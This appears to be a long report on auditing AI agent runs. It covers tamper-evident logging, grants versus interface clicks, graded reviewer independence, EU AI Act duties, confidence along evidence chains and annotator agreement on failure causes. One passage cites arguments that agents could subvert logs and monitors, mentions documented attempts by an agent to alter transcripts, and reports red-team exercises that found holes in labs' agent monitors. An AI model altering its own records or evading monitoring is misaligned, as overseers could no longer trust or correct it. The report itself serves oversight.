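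Despite the missing message, the remaining records can still support a claim about D alone, such as "D paid the amount that C specified". A copy of the message from another source, such as an independent message server, could restore the link. Reviewers should name the missing record as well as report the depth, because the formula gives n both for a complete path and for one that lacks only its last record.

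Complete records don't guarantee a useful replay either. Zhou repeatedly sent the same prompts to nine models, using the setting that should make their answers most consistent. On average, repeated answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched on 98.7% of characters, while those from Kimi K2.5 matched on 16.9%. If B's model varies as much as Kimi K2.5, a different answer on replay is weak evidence that the record is false.

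### What recorder designs capture

All these methods depend on a true record reaching the log. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) describes how a compromised logging system could suppress a real message and store a harmless substitute before the hash is computed. The hash and the outside timestamp would then be genuine, but they would protect the substitute.

Recent designs capture different things and leave different gaps:

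| Design | What it captures | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Bindschaedler and colleagues | Each proposed action, the policy checks and human approval, the command that ran and its effects, the sources and code the agent used, and who delegated the task | That every action reached the recorder, and that entries are true if an attacker controlled the machine when it wrote them |
| Emirdag | Signed records of "material" actions, such as payments, contracts and access to regulated data | That the operator submitted every such action, and that the operator and the custodian did not collude |
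| Zhou | Hashes of the inputs and outputs exchanged between agents, or between agents and people, with signatures from both sides | That the ledger's operator omitted no records |
| Brömme | Selected events, especially high-impact ones such as approvals and external tool calls, with an outside timestamp | That the captured records are genuine and complete, and that one event caused another |

Bindschaedler and colleagues built and measured prototypes, as did Zhou. Emirdag wrote a specification, and Brömme proposed a design without evaluating it. What a recorder captures also limits which claims it can help settle. Emirdag's definition of a material action might exclude the booking agent's edits to local files, and Bindschaedler and colleagues leave out the chain of thought, partly for privacy.

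All four designs store the full content of messages separately from the protected hashes. If the operator loses that content, a reviewer may be able to prove that a record existed but can't read it. This matters particularly when the verifier is a person, who can't tell from a hash whether an approval covered an action.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say explicitly that they do not aim for completeness, but they suggest a way to improve it. The gateway that handles tool calls could run on protected hardware that certifies which program is running. An outsider could then confirm that the gateway was running a published, unmodified version, which would make it harder for the operator to bypass the recorder. They leave this for future work and note that an attacker might still compromise the certification key.

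### Logging tools as part of the security boundary

Most of these designs treat a dishonest operator or an outside attacker as the main threat to the record, but the agent itself may also be a threat. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026) of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, argues that logs and monitoring are useful against an adversarial agent only if the agent can't subvert them. The argument is partly about future systems, since current ones still seem relatively bad at concealing misbehaviour. Recent incidents left plenty of evidence in reasoning traces and logs, although investigators of the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident documented attempts to alter transcripts.

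Rein recommends treating everything an agent produces, including its transcripts and reasoning, as untrusted input. The tools that record and display this material then become "security-critical infrastructure", and their developers should protect them as they would a payment system or a password store. Display tools need this protection because reviewers usually read logs through a viewer, and a viewer that displays an intact log incorrectly can mislead them.

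There is some evidence that monitoring systems themselves need checking. METR's *Updates* list two three-week exercises in 2026 in which researchers tried to defeat the internal agent-monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities. A reviewer checking an important link should therefore record which tool displayed the evidence and, where possible, compare what it showed with the stored file.

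## What does a reviewer's signature establish?

Once the records match, a reviewer has to sign a conclusion. A line such as "Reviewed and approved, 5 April" is easy to authenticate, but it could mean several things, and a reader who misinterprets it may rely on a check that nobody made.

### Five things a person may confirm

For the claim about the March emails, an operator could ask a reviewer to confirm any of these:

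| What the person confirms | The question | What the answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| The event occurred | Did the agent send tx-19? | Matching entries in the agent's log and the gateway's log |
| The context is complete | Does the file include every instruction, blocked attempt and earlier draft that bears on the email? | Records from each phase of the run, including some that the agent's team did not write |
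| The action met the policy | Did a valid grant cover this recipient and this attachment? | The policy in force that day and the grant log |
| The interpretation is right | Could the recipient work out a customer's identity from the letter? | Someone who reads the letter and knows the business |
| The claim follows | Do the findings on single emails support a claim about all of them? | Evidence that the records cover every March email, and the decision rule |

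A signature on one row is not evidence for the other rows. A reviewer who has matched the records of tx-19 can sign the first and third rows for that email, but writing "approved" on the whole file would not confirm the March claim.

Financial auditors separate their checks in a similar way. ISA 315, their standard on identifying risks of misstatement, lists cut-off alongside occurrence and completeness. Checking cut-off means checking whether a transaction belongs to the period that reports it. The March claim also has a cut-off problem if the agent sends an email just before midnight on 31 March and the gateway delivers it on 1 April.

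### A click and a grant

In the email case, a click in the agent's chat window did not count as approval of tx-23. A grant differs from a click in who writes the record and what the record covers.

When a person clicks "confirm", the agent's own software logs an event under that person's account. A grant comes from an authorization server, which the agent does not control. The agent carries the grant in an access token, and others can verify the token by checking its signature or asking the server. The firm's grants include the attachment's hash, so a grant no longer covers the email if the agent swaps the attachment after approval.

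A September 2026 draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes technical standards for the internet, makes the same distinction. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, the draft states that confirmations in an interface "do not by themselves constitute authorization" and requires a link to a grant from the server. An earlier IETF draft from March, *AI-Auth* (2026), already required the identity of the user who delegated a task to inform authorization decisions and appear in the audit trail. But the September draft's minimum audit fields include the requested action without arguments such as an email's recipient. An operator could log every required field and still be unable to show whom the agent had permission to email.

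Suppose a policy requires a person to approve each action together with the arguments that determine its effect. By the authorization corollary in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, a sound decision rule cannot return "supported" unless the independent records show such an approval for every action.

If the claim is false, "supported" is wrong anyway. If it is true, the proof compares the actual world with one that differs only in that nobody gave the approval in question. The independent records never showed that approval, so they can be identical in both worlds. The agent's own records can be identical too, because the paper assumes only that the audited party invents no actions, and that party's interface could still log a confirmation that no person gave. By the same-records lemma, the rule must return "undecidable".

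Suppose the server logs a person's approval of an email to the outside law firm but not the attachment's hash. The log would be the same whether the person approved the contract that went out or a different document.

The paper objects to requiring a separate approval for each action, as some people would, because constant requests may encourage automation bias, the tendency to accept whatever a machine proposes. An approval for a defined batch can still be checked, since it can list what it covers, such as ten documents for one recipient. But a single lapse in the reviewer's attention then affects all ten.

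Approvals can also cover evidence. *Context Lineage Assurance for Non-Human Identities in Critical Multi-Agent Systems* (Malkapuram, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) proposes this for FedRAMP, the US government's programme for authorizing cloud services. In this design, agents run security scans and assemble the security plan, and officials review the plan and accept the remaining risk. The system logs each approval as a signed event tied to the evidence it concerns. The official can't later deny the approval, and an independent assessor can confirm that the evidence hasn't changed since the agents collected it.

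Neither a click nor a grant shows what the person understood. A grant specifies the exact bytes of an attachment, but the person saw whatever the approval screen displayed and may not have opened the file. A record of the screen would help show what the person was shown, but not whether they read it.

### What a professional's signature promises

Auditors limit what they promise when they sign. ISAE 3000, the assurance standard behind the auditable-claim definition, allows two levels of assurance, neither of which is a guarantee. In a reasonable assurance engagement, the practitioner gives an opinion on whether the subject meets the criteria. A limited assurance engagement involves less work, and the practitioner reports only whether anything came to light that suggests the subject does not meet the criteria.

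*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* states that its verdicts on agents, including "supported", are not assurance opinions. The paper leaves out sampling, auditor independence, and materiality (how large an error must be to matter). A buyer should therefore not treat a "supported" verdict as an audit firm's signed opinion.

Aviation puts more weight on who does the checking. DO-178C, the main standard for software in civil aircraft, assigns software a level based on how serious a failure could be. Higher levels require more verification and more independence in that verification. Verification is independent when someone other than the item's developer, or a suitable tool, checks the item. IEEE 1012, a general standard for verifying systems and software, distinguishes technical, managerial and financial independence. An outside tester may lack financial independence if the development manager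 controls their budget.

A reviewer may have no ties to the developer and still use the same AI model as the agent under review, a problem these rules were not designed to address.

### Grading a reviewer's independence

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose grading three kinds of independence from 0 to 3:

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI tools share with the agent | Whose tampering the evidence would reveal |
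|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | The same model, prompts, tools and hosting | Nobody's, since it is the agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The agent's, as with logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organization that the audited company pays | At most a cloud service | Also the operator's or provider's, if they change a record after signing it |
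| 3 | An organization that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component | Also the provider's, if it invents a record before signing it |

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because a single weakness is enough for someone to get a favourable opinion they don't deserve. Even a regulator's own auditor gets a 0 if it uses the agent's model to review the agent's account of itself.

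Two rules make the grades hard to evade. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the grade for shared tools can't exceed 1. AI systems may gather evidence, but a named person must issue the opinion and have the authority to withhold it, because a signature is weak evidence that the work deserved it if the signer could not have refused.

People do well on the second scale. When a person repeats an important check, that check gets grade 3 because the person shares no AI component with the agent. Checks that the person only reads about, for instance in a summary by a model from the agent's family, don't get this credit. People and models may also find the same cases hard, which a list of shared components can't show.

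The grades reflect who could have altered a record, but an authentic record can still cover too little. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a verification company that monitored 3,413 public web addresses. It had to exclude 74 because its own tool could read only the first 8,388,608 bytes of a page. Each hash was correct only for that part of the page. The protocol therefore requires each important record to show whether the observation finished, what population it came from and what the auditor excluded.

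Ghanem and Al-Bander estimate how much independence matters by modeling a company whose agent checks invoices. The company's internal audit team runs a second agent from the same model family on the provider's logs. They assume that each agent misses 10% of faults, and that 90% of those misses have a cause that makes both agents miss the fault. The second agent would then catch 9.9% of the faults the first agent missed. If the team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, the audit reports 0.6 × 9.9% = 5.9% of the missed faults. It reports none of the cases in which an operator rewrites the log, because the provider's logs would not reveal the change.

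All these inputs are assumptions. Varying two of them moves the 5.9% to anywhere from 2.0% to 15.7%, and the calculation excludes anything the human auditors find for themselves. The model is more useful for comparing two possible improvements. It suggests that hiring an outside firm matters less than having independent tools and records. If the company hires an outside firm that uses the same model family on tamper-evident records, the audit surfaces 8.9% of the missed faults in the worst category. If it keeps its internal team but gives it independent tools and better-protected records, the audit surfaces 51.6%, or 30.6% on less favourable assumptions about the tools.

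The overall grade can hide such differences. That internal team and a regulator's auditor who has independent tools but only the provider's logs both get grade 1. The regulator's audit finds nothing in its worst category, so a reader needs all three grades.

Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps less than one might expect. If n reviewers' misses have a correlation of ρ between each pair, they are worth

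n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. At ρ = 0.5, even a very large panel is worth at most two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes.

### A test with coding agents

In *Who Verifies the Builder?*, Sion and April (2026) tested two kinds of independence. An agent using Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote three small services and its own tests for them, with five runs per service. Other agents then wrote separate tests without access to the builder's conversation, first from the specification alone and then with the code. The researchers planted 46 faults in reference versions of the services and counted how many each set of tests detected.

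The builder's own tests detected 85.1% of the planted faults, while tests written by the same model in a fresh context detected 95.4%. The fresh verifier did better on eleven faults, the builder did better on one, and they tied on the other 34. The builder had usually implemented the subtle cases correctly but had not tested them.

A verifier using GPT-5.5, from a different company, detected 85.1%, no better than the builder. The model above, in which different AI tools make a large difference, gives every reviewer the same overall miss rate. Here one verifier may have been better at the task, which could explain why the result seems to conflict with that model. With only one pair of AI models, the study can't separate ability from independence, but it does show that buying a second vendor's model doesn't guarantee a stronger check.

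Sion and April also propose moving human control from the code to three artifacts:

1. **The Verification Contract**, which a person approves before any code exists. For each requirement, it lists guarantees and the evidence that each one needs. One guarantee might be that no request by one user returns a document that belongs to another.
2. **The counterexamples**, which arise during development. Each gives an input that breaks a guarantee and what the program did with it.
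3. **The assurance report**, which lists what the evidence verified, what it contradicted and what nobody verified. A person then decides whether to release the program.

The size of these artifacts depends on the requirements and risks, not the amount of code, so a person might still be able to read them when the code is too long to review.

The proposal also separates what tests can establish from what a person has to judge. Let R be what the users need, S the written specification, W the assumptions about the environment, and P the program. A correct result requires both

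P ⊨ S and S ∧ W ⊨ R,

where ⊨ means "satisfies" in the first formula and "implies" in the second. Tests against the specification are evidence for the first. The second depends on whether the specification captures what people wanted and whether the assumptions about the environment hold. A person who approves the contract is vouching for the specification, and one who accepts a risk in the final report is vouching for the assumptions.

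The study's most useful result for a human reviewer came from a bug in the researchers' test harness. The harness called every test without its arguments, so any test that needed arguments crashed on every program. This accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that the researchers had counted as invalid. The final program was correct in all 15 runs, but an automatic release rule that blocked a program if any test failed would have blocked 14 of the 15 on the evidence from the fresh verifier that used both the specification and the code.

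With those tests run properly, the rule would have blocked eight correct programs. When the researchers counted only valid tests, it would have blocked two, both because of tests about unusual passwords that the specification didn't cover. In one run, the builder had correctly explained the crashes and left its code unchanged. A reviewer who saw only the word "block" would have missed that explanation, so Sion and April recommend showing people which tests the builder disputes and why.

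The study can't show how often the rule would stop a bad program, because the builder never produced one. It also didn't try out the three artifacts. The verifiers received the specification directly, and nobody wrote a contract or signed a report. A user study is still needed to test whether such reports improve people's release decisions.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act has rules on both records and reviewers for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 12 requires such systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)". Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it does not require the logs to be tamper-evident. It also does not specify which records would settle a particular claim.

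Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations and remain aware of automation bias. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* argues that a log of confirmations is not evidence of that understanding or awareness. An operator would need other evidence, such as training records or tests of whether its reviewers notice planted errors.

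The EU AI Act's most specific human check, in Article 14(5), applies to remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Article 12 also requires these systems' logs to record who verified the results.

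This is close to a human-verified link, with named people, a defined question and a record of their answers. But under recital 73, which explains the rule, both people can come from the same organization, one of them can be the system's operator, and automatic log entries of the two verifications could be sufficient. The rule therefore secures two recorded confirmations, but the log can't show whether the second person looked at the faces or followed the first person's answer.

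These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The change took effect on 27 July, according to a timeline by FPF (2026), a privacy think tank. Under the amended *Article 113*, the duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration, as the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already come under EU safety law. Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use, so an agent that screens job applicants may fall under the December 2027 date, while one that repairs date code normally would not.

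In the United States, two NIST drafts from 2026 are relevant to the evidence, though neither creates a legal duty. NIST AI 300-1, from July, offers templates for documenting datasets and models but leaves complete systems to future work. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* notes that the templates have no defined field for an approval step, because that step is part of the system. NIST AI 200-2, from August, is about evaluating AI systems and warns that benchmarks often measure proxies.

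Six US companies have also promised outside audits. In September 2026, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). On 3 December, the White House announced that each would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December. The companies also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same date (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

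An auditor that a company chooses and pays would get at most grade 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. The reported commitments contain no requirements for the other two scales, so an auditor could meet the December deadline while using the company's own model to read logs that the company can rewrite.

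## How does doubt add up along a chain?

Suppose a chain has 20 links, a reviewer has signed each one, and each signature has a 98% chance of being right. If the claim needs every link, and an error at one link makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, the chance that all 20 are right is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

If each link in a 20-link chain independently has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is about 82%. Raising that to 95% would require each link to have about a 99.7% chance of being right. If any link is wrong, the chain no longer supports the claim, although the claim may still be true because the agent may have behaved well anyway.

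Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, encountered this problem in a small part of a safety case about AI and cyberattacks. For that part to reach 95% confidence, each of its seven components needed about 99.3%. They expected such levels to be very hard to achieve, particularly for judgements about the future.

### When errors are not independent

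Errors in a chain often share a cause. A reviewer who has misread the policy will probably make the same mistake at every link that depends on it.

To see how much this matters, imagine 100 chains of 20 links, with each link wrong in exactly two of the 100. If the errors all fall in the same two chains, the other 98 are sound. If no two errors ever fall in the same chain, they spoil 40 chains and leave 60. Independent errors spoil about 33. In general, if dᵢ is the doubt about link i (one minus the confidence in it), then

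max(0, 1 − Σdᵢ) ≤ P(every link is right) ≤ min(1 − dᵢ).

The chain is at most as certain as its weakest link, and its certainty is no lower than one minus the sum of the doubts about each link. For 20 links at 98% each, that means between 60% and 98%. The lower bound holds whether or not the links are independent, although Barrett and colleagues describe it as assuming independence. This is because the chance that at least one link is wrong can never exceed the sum of the separate chances.

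The product is also exact for links that depend on each other, if each confidence assumes that the earlier links hold. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) takes an example from Barrett and colleagues, in which an operator must take a dangerous AI system offline within a week. Monitoring has to detect a new kind of attack, the team has to update the safety case, and the operator has to remove the system. The confidences are 48%, 81% and 56%, and each of the later two assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Their product, about 22%, is the right answer, whereas the lower bound is zero. A reviewer can use the same method by asking of each link, "If everything before this is right, how likely is this to be right?"

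In *Assurance 2.0* (2020), Bloomfield and Rushby recommended multiplying confidence through a whole argument, provided that its claims were independent. They now advise against this as a general method, because the product falls as the argument grows, almost regardless of how its parts relate. They still recommend multiplication for steps that build on one another, as the links of an evidence chain often do.

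### What a second reviewer adds

A second reviewer can reduce the doubt about each link. If two reviewers each miss 20% of faults and their misses are independent, they both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the share becomes

p² + ρp(1 − p),

where p is each reviewer's miss rate. At ρ = 0.5 this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.12, so the pair misses 12% of faults, three times as many as independent reviewers would.

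Suppose one link in ten is faulty before anyone checks it. If one reviewer misses 20% of faults, 2% of links have an undetected fault, and a 20-link chain has a 67% chance of containing none. A second, independent reviewer with the same miss rate raises this to 92%, but one whose misses correlate with the first reviewer's at 0.5 raises it only to 79%. Shared causes of error make the second review of a link less useful, although they help along a chain because they concentrate the errors in fewer chains.

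*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) splits the joint error of two readers into the same two terms. In the worst case, the weaker reader makes all of the better reader's mistakes, so the joint error equals the better reader's error rate. Readers with error rates of 10% and 5% could therefore both be wrong between 0.5% of the time, if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time. Where they fall in this range can't be determined from their individual error rates.

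Automated reviewers' errors can be highly correlated. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two classifiers in a triage system were each wrong in just under 20% of 82,332 cases. Both were wrong in 13.4% of cases, compared with the 3.8% that independence would predict, and their errors had a correlation of 0.61. Larger panels can have the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine AI judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with the less than 0.1% that independence would predict.

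People may share fewer errors than models do, or different ones. The next section covers how often human reviewers agree, but agreement alone can't show how often they share errors, because two reviewers who miss the same fault also agree. Measuring shared errors requires cases with known answers, such as runs with planted faults.

### Separate lines of evidence

A reviewer whose chain is 67% likely to be sound could look for a second chain of evidence for the same claim. If the second chain is equally likely to be sound and fails independently of the first, the chance that at least one is sound is about 89%. Adding five more necessary links to the first chain would lower its chance of being sound to 60%. Extra links are worthwhile only if the claim needs them or they make existing links more certain.

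Bloomfield and Rushby show how much the structure matters with three supporting claims at 90%, 85% and 80%:

| How the three relate to the main claim | Calculation | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| All are necessary, and nothing is known about dependence | 1 − (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20) | at least 55% |
| All are necessary and independent | 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 | 61% |
| Each supports the whole claim, but they share all their doubts as far as possible | the highest of the three | 90% |
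| Each supports the whole claim, with independent doubts | 1 − 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.20 | 99.7% |

Safety engineers call an argument with several such lines "multi-legged". *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) explains why a second leg can reduce doubt that more evidence for the first can't. Let p be the chance that a leg's assumptions are false, and α the doubt that its evidence leaves if they are true. If the claim gets no credit when the assumptions fail, the total doubt is α(1 − p) + p. More testing reduces α, but the total can't fall below p.

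With α and p both at 10%, one leg gives 81% confidence. A second leg of the same kind raises this to 89.1% if the two sets of assumptions fail independently, and adds nothing if they always fail together. These figures are cautious because they give no extra credit when both legs are sound. In some real arguments, the legs use the same evidence and differ only in the team that analysed it. Such legs protect against one team's mistakes, but not against a false record that both teams read.

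The booking example has a similar weakness. The agent's logged test run and the developer's rerun use the same tests, so they are not independent evidence that the date code works, and an error in the tests affects both results. Reading the changed code avoids that problem, but the tests may be based on a mistaken idea of what the code should do, and the reader may share it.

*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) modelled this kind of shared flaw. One leg of the argument was a long series of tests without a failure, and the other was a proof that the program matched its specification. The tests needed an oracle, a procedure for deciding whether each result was correct, and an error in the specification could also make the oracle wrong. With one set of illustrative numbers, each leg alone left 12% doubt and the two together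 left 4.5%. Multiplying the doubts as if they were independent would have given 1.4%. In most of the paper's examples, the second leg helped less as errors in the specification and the oracle became more closely linked.

A successful second leg could even reduce confidence. In one example, testing alone gave 99.96% confidence, and adding a successful proof lowered this to 96.7%. In the model, any program would pass against a wrong specification, but a faulty program would almost never pass against a correct one. Faultless programs were also assumed to be rare, so a pass raised the chance that the specification was wrong from 0.04% to 3.7%. Littlewood and Wright doubt that real experts would hold some of the beliefs behind this example. Still, when a check that rarely passes does pass, a reviewer has reason to examine the check.

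### A ledger of what the evidence covers

These calculations include only the links that somebody thought to add. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (Huang, 2026) proposes a ledger that also lists the questions the evidence doesn't answer.

Huang writes each requirement as a logical formula about a run, then asks what information someone would need to decide whether the run met it. The requirements that a particular viewpoint can decide form an "information fragment":

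| Viewpoint | Information available | A requirement it can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Assessor, after the run | The complete log | The agent ran a diagnostic after each repair |
| Agent, when choosing an action | Everything it has written and received so far | The action rests on facts that nothing has since contradicted |
| Gate, before a tool call | The same text and the proposed call | The agent doesn't restore a phone line after reading that its contract has ended |

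If the customer database could be wrong, none of the three fragments covers whether the contract had really ended. This follows from a version of the same-records lemma.

Huang tested the approach on 456 telecom runs from tau2-bench, using an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The benchmark's final-outcome check failed 231 runs. Adding a checker for 19 substantive rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391. This checker found 30 runs in which the agent had restored a line after reading that the contract had ended, 22 of which had passed the outcome check. Adding a check for unsupported actions raised the total to 401, and adding a monitor trained to predict failures raised it to 407.

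The monitor and the outcome check flagged 161 runs in common, while independent checks with the same flag rates would have overlapped on about 93. This agreement is weak confirmation because the monitor was trained on the outcome check's verdicts. Huang counts two sources that share labels as "one witness, not two". The monitor also missed all 30 forbidden restorations.

Each obligation in the ledger specifies a system, a requirement, the situations in which it applies, and a standard of proof. An exact standard covers every possible run under stated assumptions. A suite standard asks for no violations in a named set of runs, and a risk standard limits the probability of a violation. The ledger then gives each obligation one of three statuses:

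- **Established:** the evidence meets the standard.
- **Addressed but not established:** a configured method could meet the standard, but the evidence so far doesn't.
- **Unaddressed:** no configured method could meet it.

Evidence about one deployment doesn't apply to another. Huang defines a deployment as the model together with its prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment, so changing any of these creates a new one. For example, a gate that blocks forbidden restorations gives an exact guarantee for the system with the gate, but the system without it still has 30 violations. The old runs also can't show how well the gated system follows the other rules, because nobody has observed what the agent does after the gate refuses a restoration.

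This rule is demanding for operators who update their models often. They can still argue that a change does not affect a requirement, but that argument becomes another link with its own doubt. Within one deployment, operators can add upper limits on separate risks without assuming that the risks are independent.

The residual has three parts. The first is the 49 runs that no method flagged. They aren't evidence of compliance, because a fault that no method targets would go unflagged. The second is the obligations that the evidence hasn't established, including any limit on how often the agent would break the policy in real use. The third is requirements that nobody has written down. For example, if someone feeds an agent true facts chosen to mislead it, every check in the study could pass. A person may notice this and add a requirement about where facts come from, but no method can certify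 that the list of requirements is complete.

The study tests the bookkeeping more than the checkers, most of which were simple stand-ins for published methods. Two separately written versions of the rule checker agreed on all 9,120 verdicts, but both used the same interpretation of the rules and would share any error in it. Huang acknowledges that their agreement is evidence that the code is right but doesn't show that the interpretation is.

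### If the numbers are guesses

The 98% in the first example is someone's judgement rather than a measurement, and so are most confidence figures for single links. Small differences in these figures can greatly change the confidence in the whole chain. If a chain has 20 independent links, 95% confidence in each link gives 36% confidence in the chain, while 99% gives 82%. Few reviewers could explain why a link should get 99% rather than 95%.

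Bloomfield and Rushby discuss a critique by Graydon and Holloway, who examined 12 methods for calculating confidence and found that all of them could produce implausible results. With some methods, the calculated confidence could stay high when 19 supporting claims were strong and a twentieth was almost certainly false. Bloomfield and Rushby respond that reviewers should reject an argument with such a claim before calculating confidence. They also give examples of harm from both numerical and verbal estimates. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical estimates that understated the risk, while engineers had serious concerns that they had not expressed as numbers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, officials interpreted the words "fair chance" differently.

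Rough estimates can still support a firm conclusion. If each of 20 independent links is between 95% and 99%, the chain can't reach 95%. The bounds don't require guessing how errors are related, but they still depend on the estimates for single links. For 20 links at 98%, the bounds are 60% and 98%, so the result can depend heavily on whether the errors share causes.

Another option is to count doubts instead of estimating probabilities. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a measure that reports how many of the identified doubts have been resolved, such as "18 out of 20". This avoids invented percentages, but it doesn't show how much the two unresolved doubts matter. A ledger that names them is more useful because a decision-maker can judge whether either is serious.

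Reviewers can also replace some guesses with measurements. In the test by Dai and colleagues, groups of three readers, deciding by majority vote, missed 63% of the altered records. If one link in ten had an alteration that subtle, and reading were the only check, a 20-link chain would have about a 73% chance of containing at least one undetected alteration. The one-in-ten rate is still a guess, and replacing it requires counting faults across many runs.

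## How well do people agree on what happened in a long run?

To count the faults in a set of runs, people have to decide what counts as a fault and where it happened, and two careful people may decide differently. The main evidence on this comes from annotation studies, in which people read the stored records of agent runs and label them. Researchers mostly do these studies to create test material for automated reviewers, and they often measure human agreement on only part of the work. People usually agreed on whether an agent had completed its task, but much less often on which step had caused a failure.

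### Did the agent complete the task?

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate a desktop computer. The tasks took about 60 steps on average, and most involved several applications. Ten graduate students in AI read the instruction, actions and screenshots for each run, then marked every item on a checklist as pass or fail. An agent counted as completing the task only if it passed every item. For three of the six agents, a second student independently marked 30% of the runs.

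The two students reached the same verdict on completion in 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% of runs, depending on the agent. High agreement can be misleading when one verdict is much more common than the other. The agent with the highest agreement, OpenCUA-72B, completed only 5.1% of its tasks. Two people who each marked a random 5.1% of its runs as complete would agree on about 90% of runs, since 0.051² + 0.949² ≈ 0.903.

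Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If Pₒ is the observed share of agreement and Pₑ is the share expected by chance, then

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For OpenCUA-72B, the formula gives (0.986 − 0.903) / (1 − 0.903) ≈ 0.86, which matches the reported figure. Kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 across the three agents, so frequent failure alone does not explain the high agreement.

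The students also marked the step at which each failed run went wrong, but according to the paper's appendix, the agreement figures cover only completion. Readers could easily assume that the figures cover causes too, because the main text gives them in a sentence about isolating the root cause.

### Which step caused the failure?

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured agreement about causes. Its 22 reviewers, all master's or doctoral students in computer science, read failed runs in which several components with different roles, such as a planner and a verifier, worked on one task. The runs averaged 156 steps. For each run, the reviewer named the responsible role and the root-cause step, and cited evidence from the record. The root-cause step was the earliest one that introduced a decisive error still unrepaired at the end of the run. An AI model summarized the activity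 to help reviewers navigate the record, but did not suggest a cause.

Two or three students independently labelled 294 of the runs, which gave 310 pairs of labels. The labels in a pair named the same role 66.1% of the time and the same step 40.3% of the time. Most disagreements about the step were large, with 38.1% of pairs more than 20 steps apart and only 10% one to five steps apart. When two students blamed different roles, their chosen steps were typically 42 steps apart, which suggests that they had different explanations of the failure.

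These students had already practised in an earlier round on 100 other runs, where they chose the same step only 24.7% of the time. Practice may have helped, but some of the improvement could have come from easier runs in the second round.

Readers could reasonably differ over one of the benchmark's runs. A user wanted a three-day trip for less than $1,200, and a search returned accommodation prices without specifying whether they were per night. At step 73 the accommodation agent recorded one property's nightly price as the total for two nights. At step 74 it made the same mistake with the property the agents eventually chose. The verifier approved the budget, and the manager later corrected a different sum without noticing the lodging error. At the nightly rate, flights and lodging alone cost $1,230.

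The reference label is step 73, where the misreading first appeared. A reader could also defend step 74, where the price that broke the budget entered the plan, because the log doesn't establish that the first mistake led to the second. Someone else might look for another cause, because the benchmark's automatic check had failed the run for violations of common sense and never tested the budget.

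A completion check examines the state an agent left behind, whereas identifying the cause of a failure requires judging how a run that never happened would have gone. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as the decisive error if correcting it, with everything before it unchanged and everything after it done correctly, would have turned the failure into a success. The reviewers inferred this from the record without rerunning the agents to test it.

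Long runs also contain many candidates for the critical error. In a pilot study, Qi and colleagues asked three computer science undergraduates to examine 50 failed runs containing 1,373 steps in total. The students could mark a step as wrong only if they could cite something it contradicted, such as an instruction or an earlier result. All three marked the same 381 steps, an average of 7.6 per run, but only one error in each run was critical.

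The paper measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which extends the correction for chance to three or more reviewers. Fleiss' kappa averages the agreement over all pairs of reviewers and estimates chance agreement from how often the whole group used each label. Kappa was 0.538 for whether a step was wrong. If the group marked 30% of steps as wrong, this kappa would mean that pairs of students agreed on about 81% of steps on average, compared with 58% by chance.

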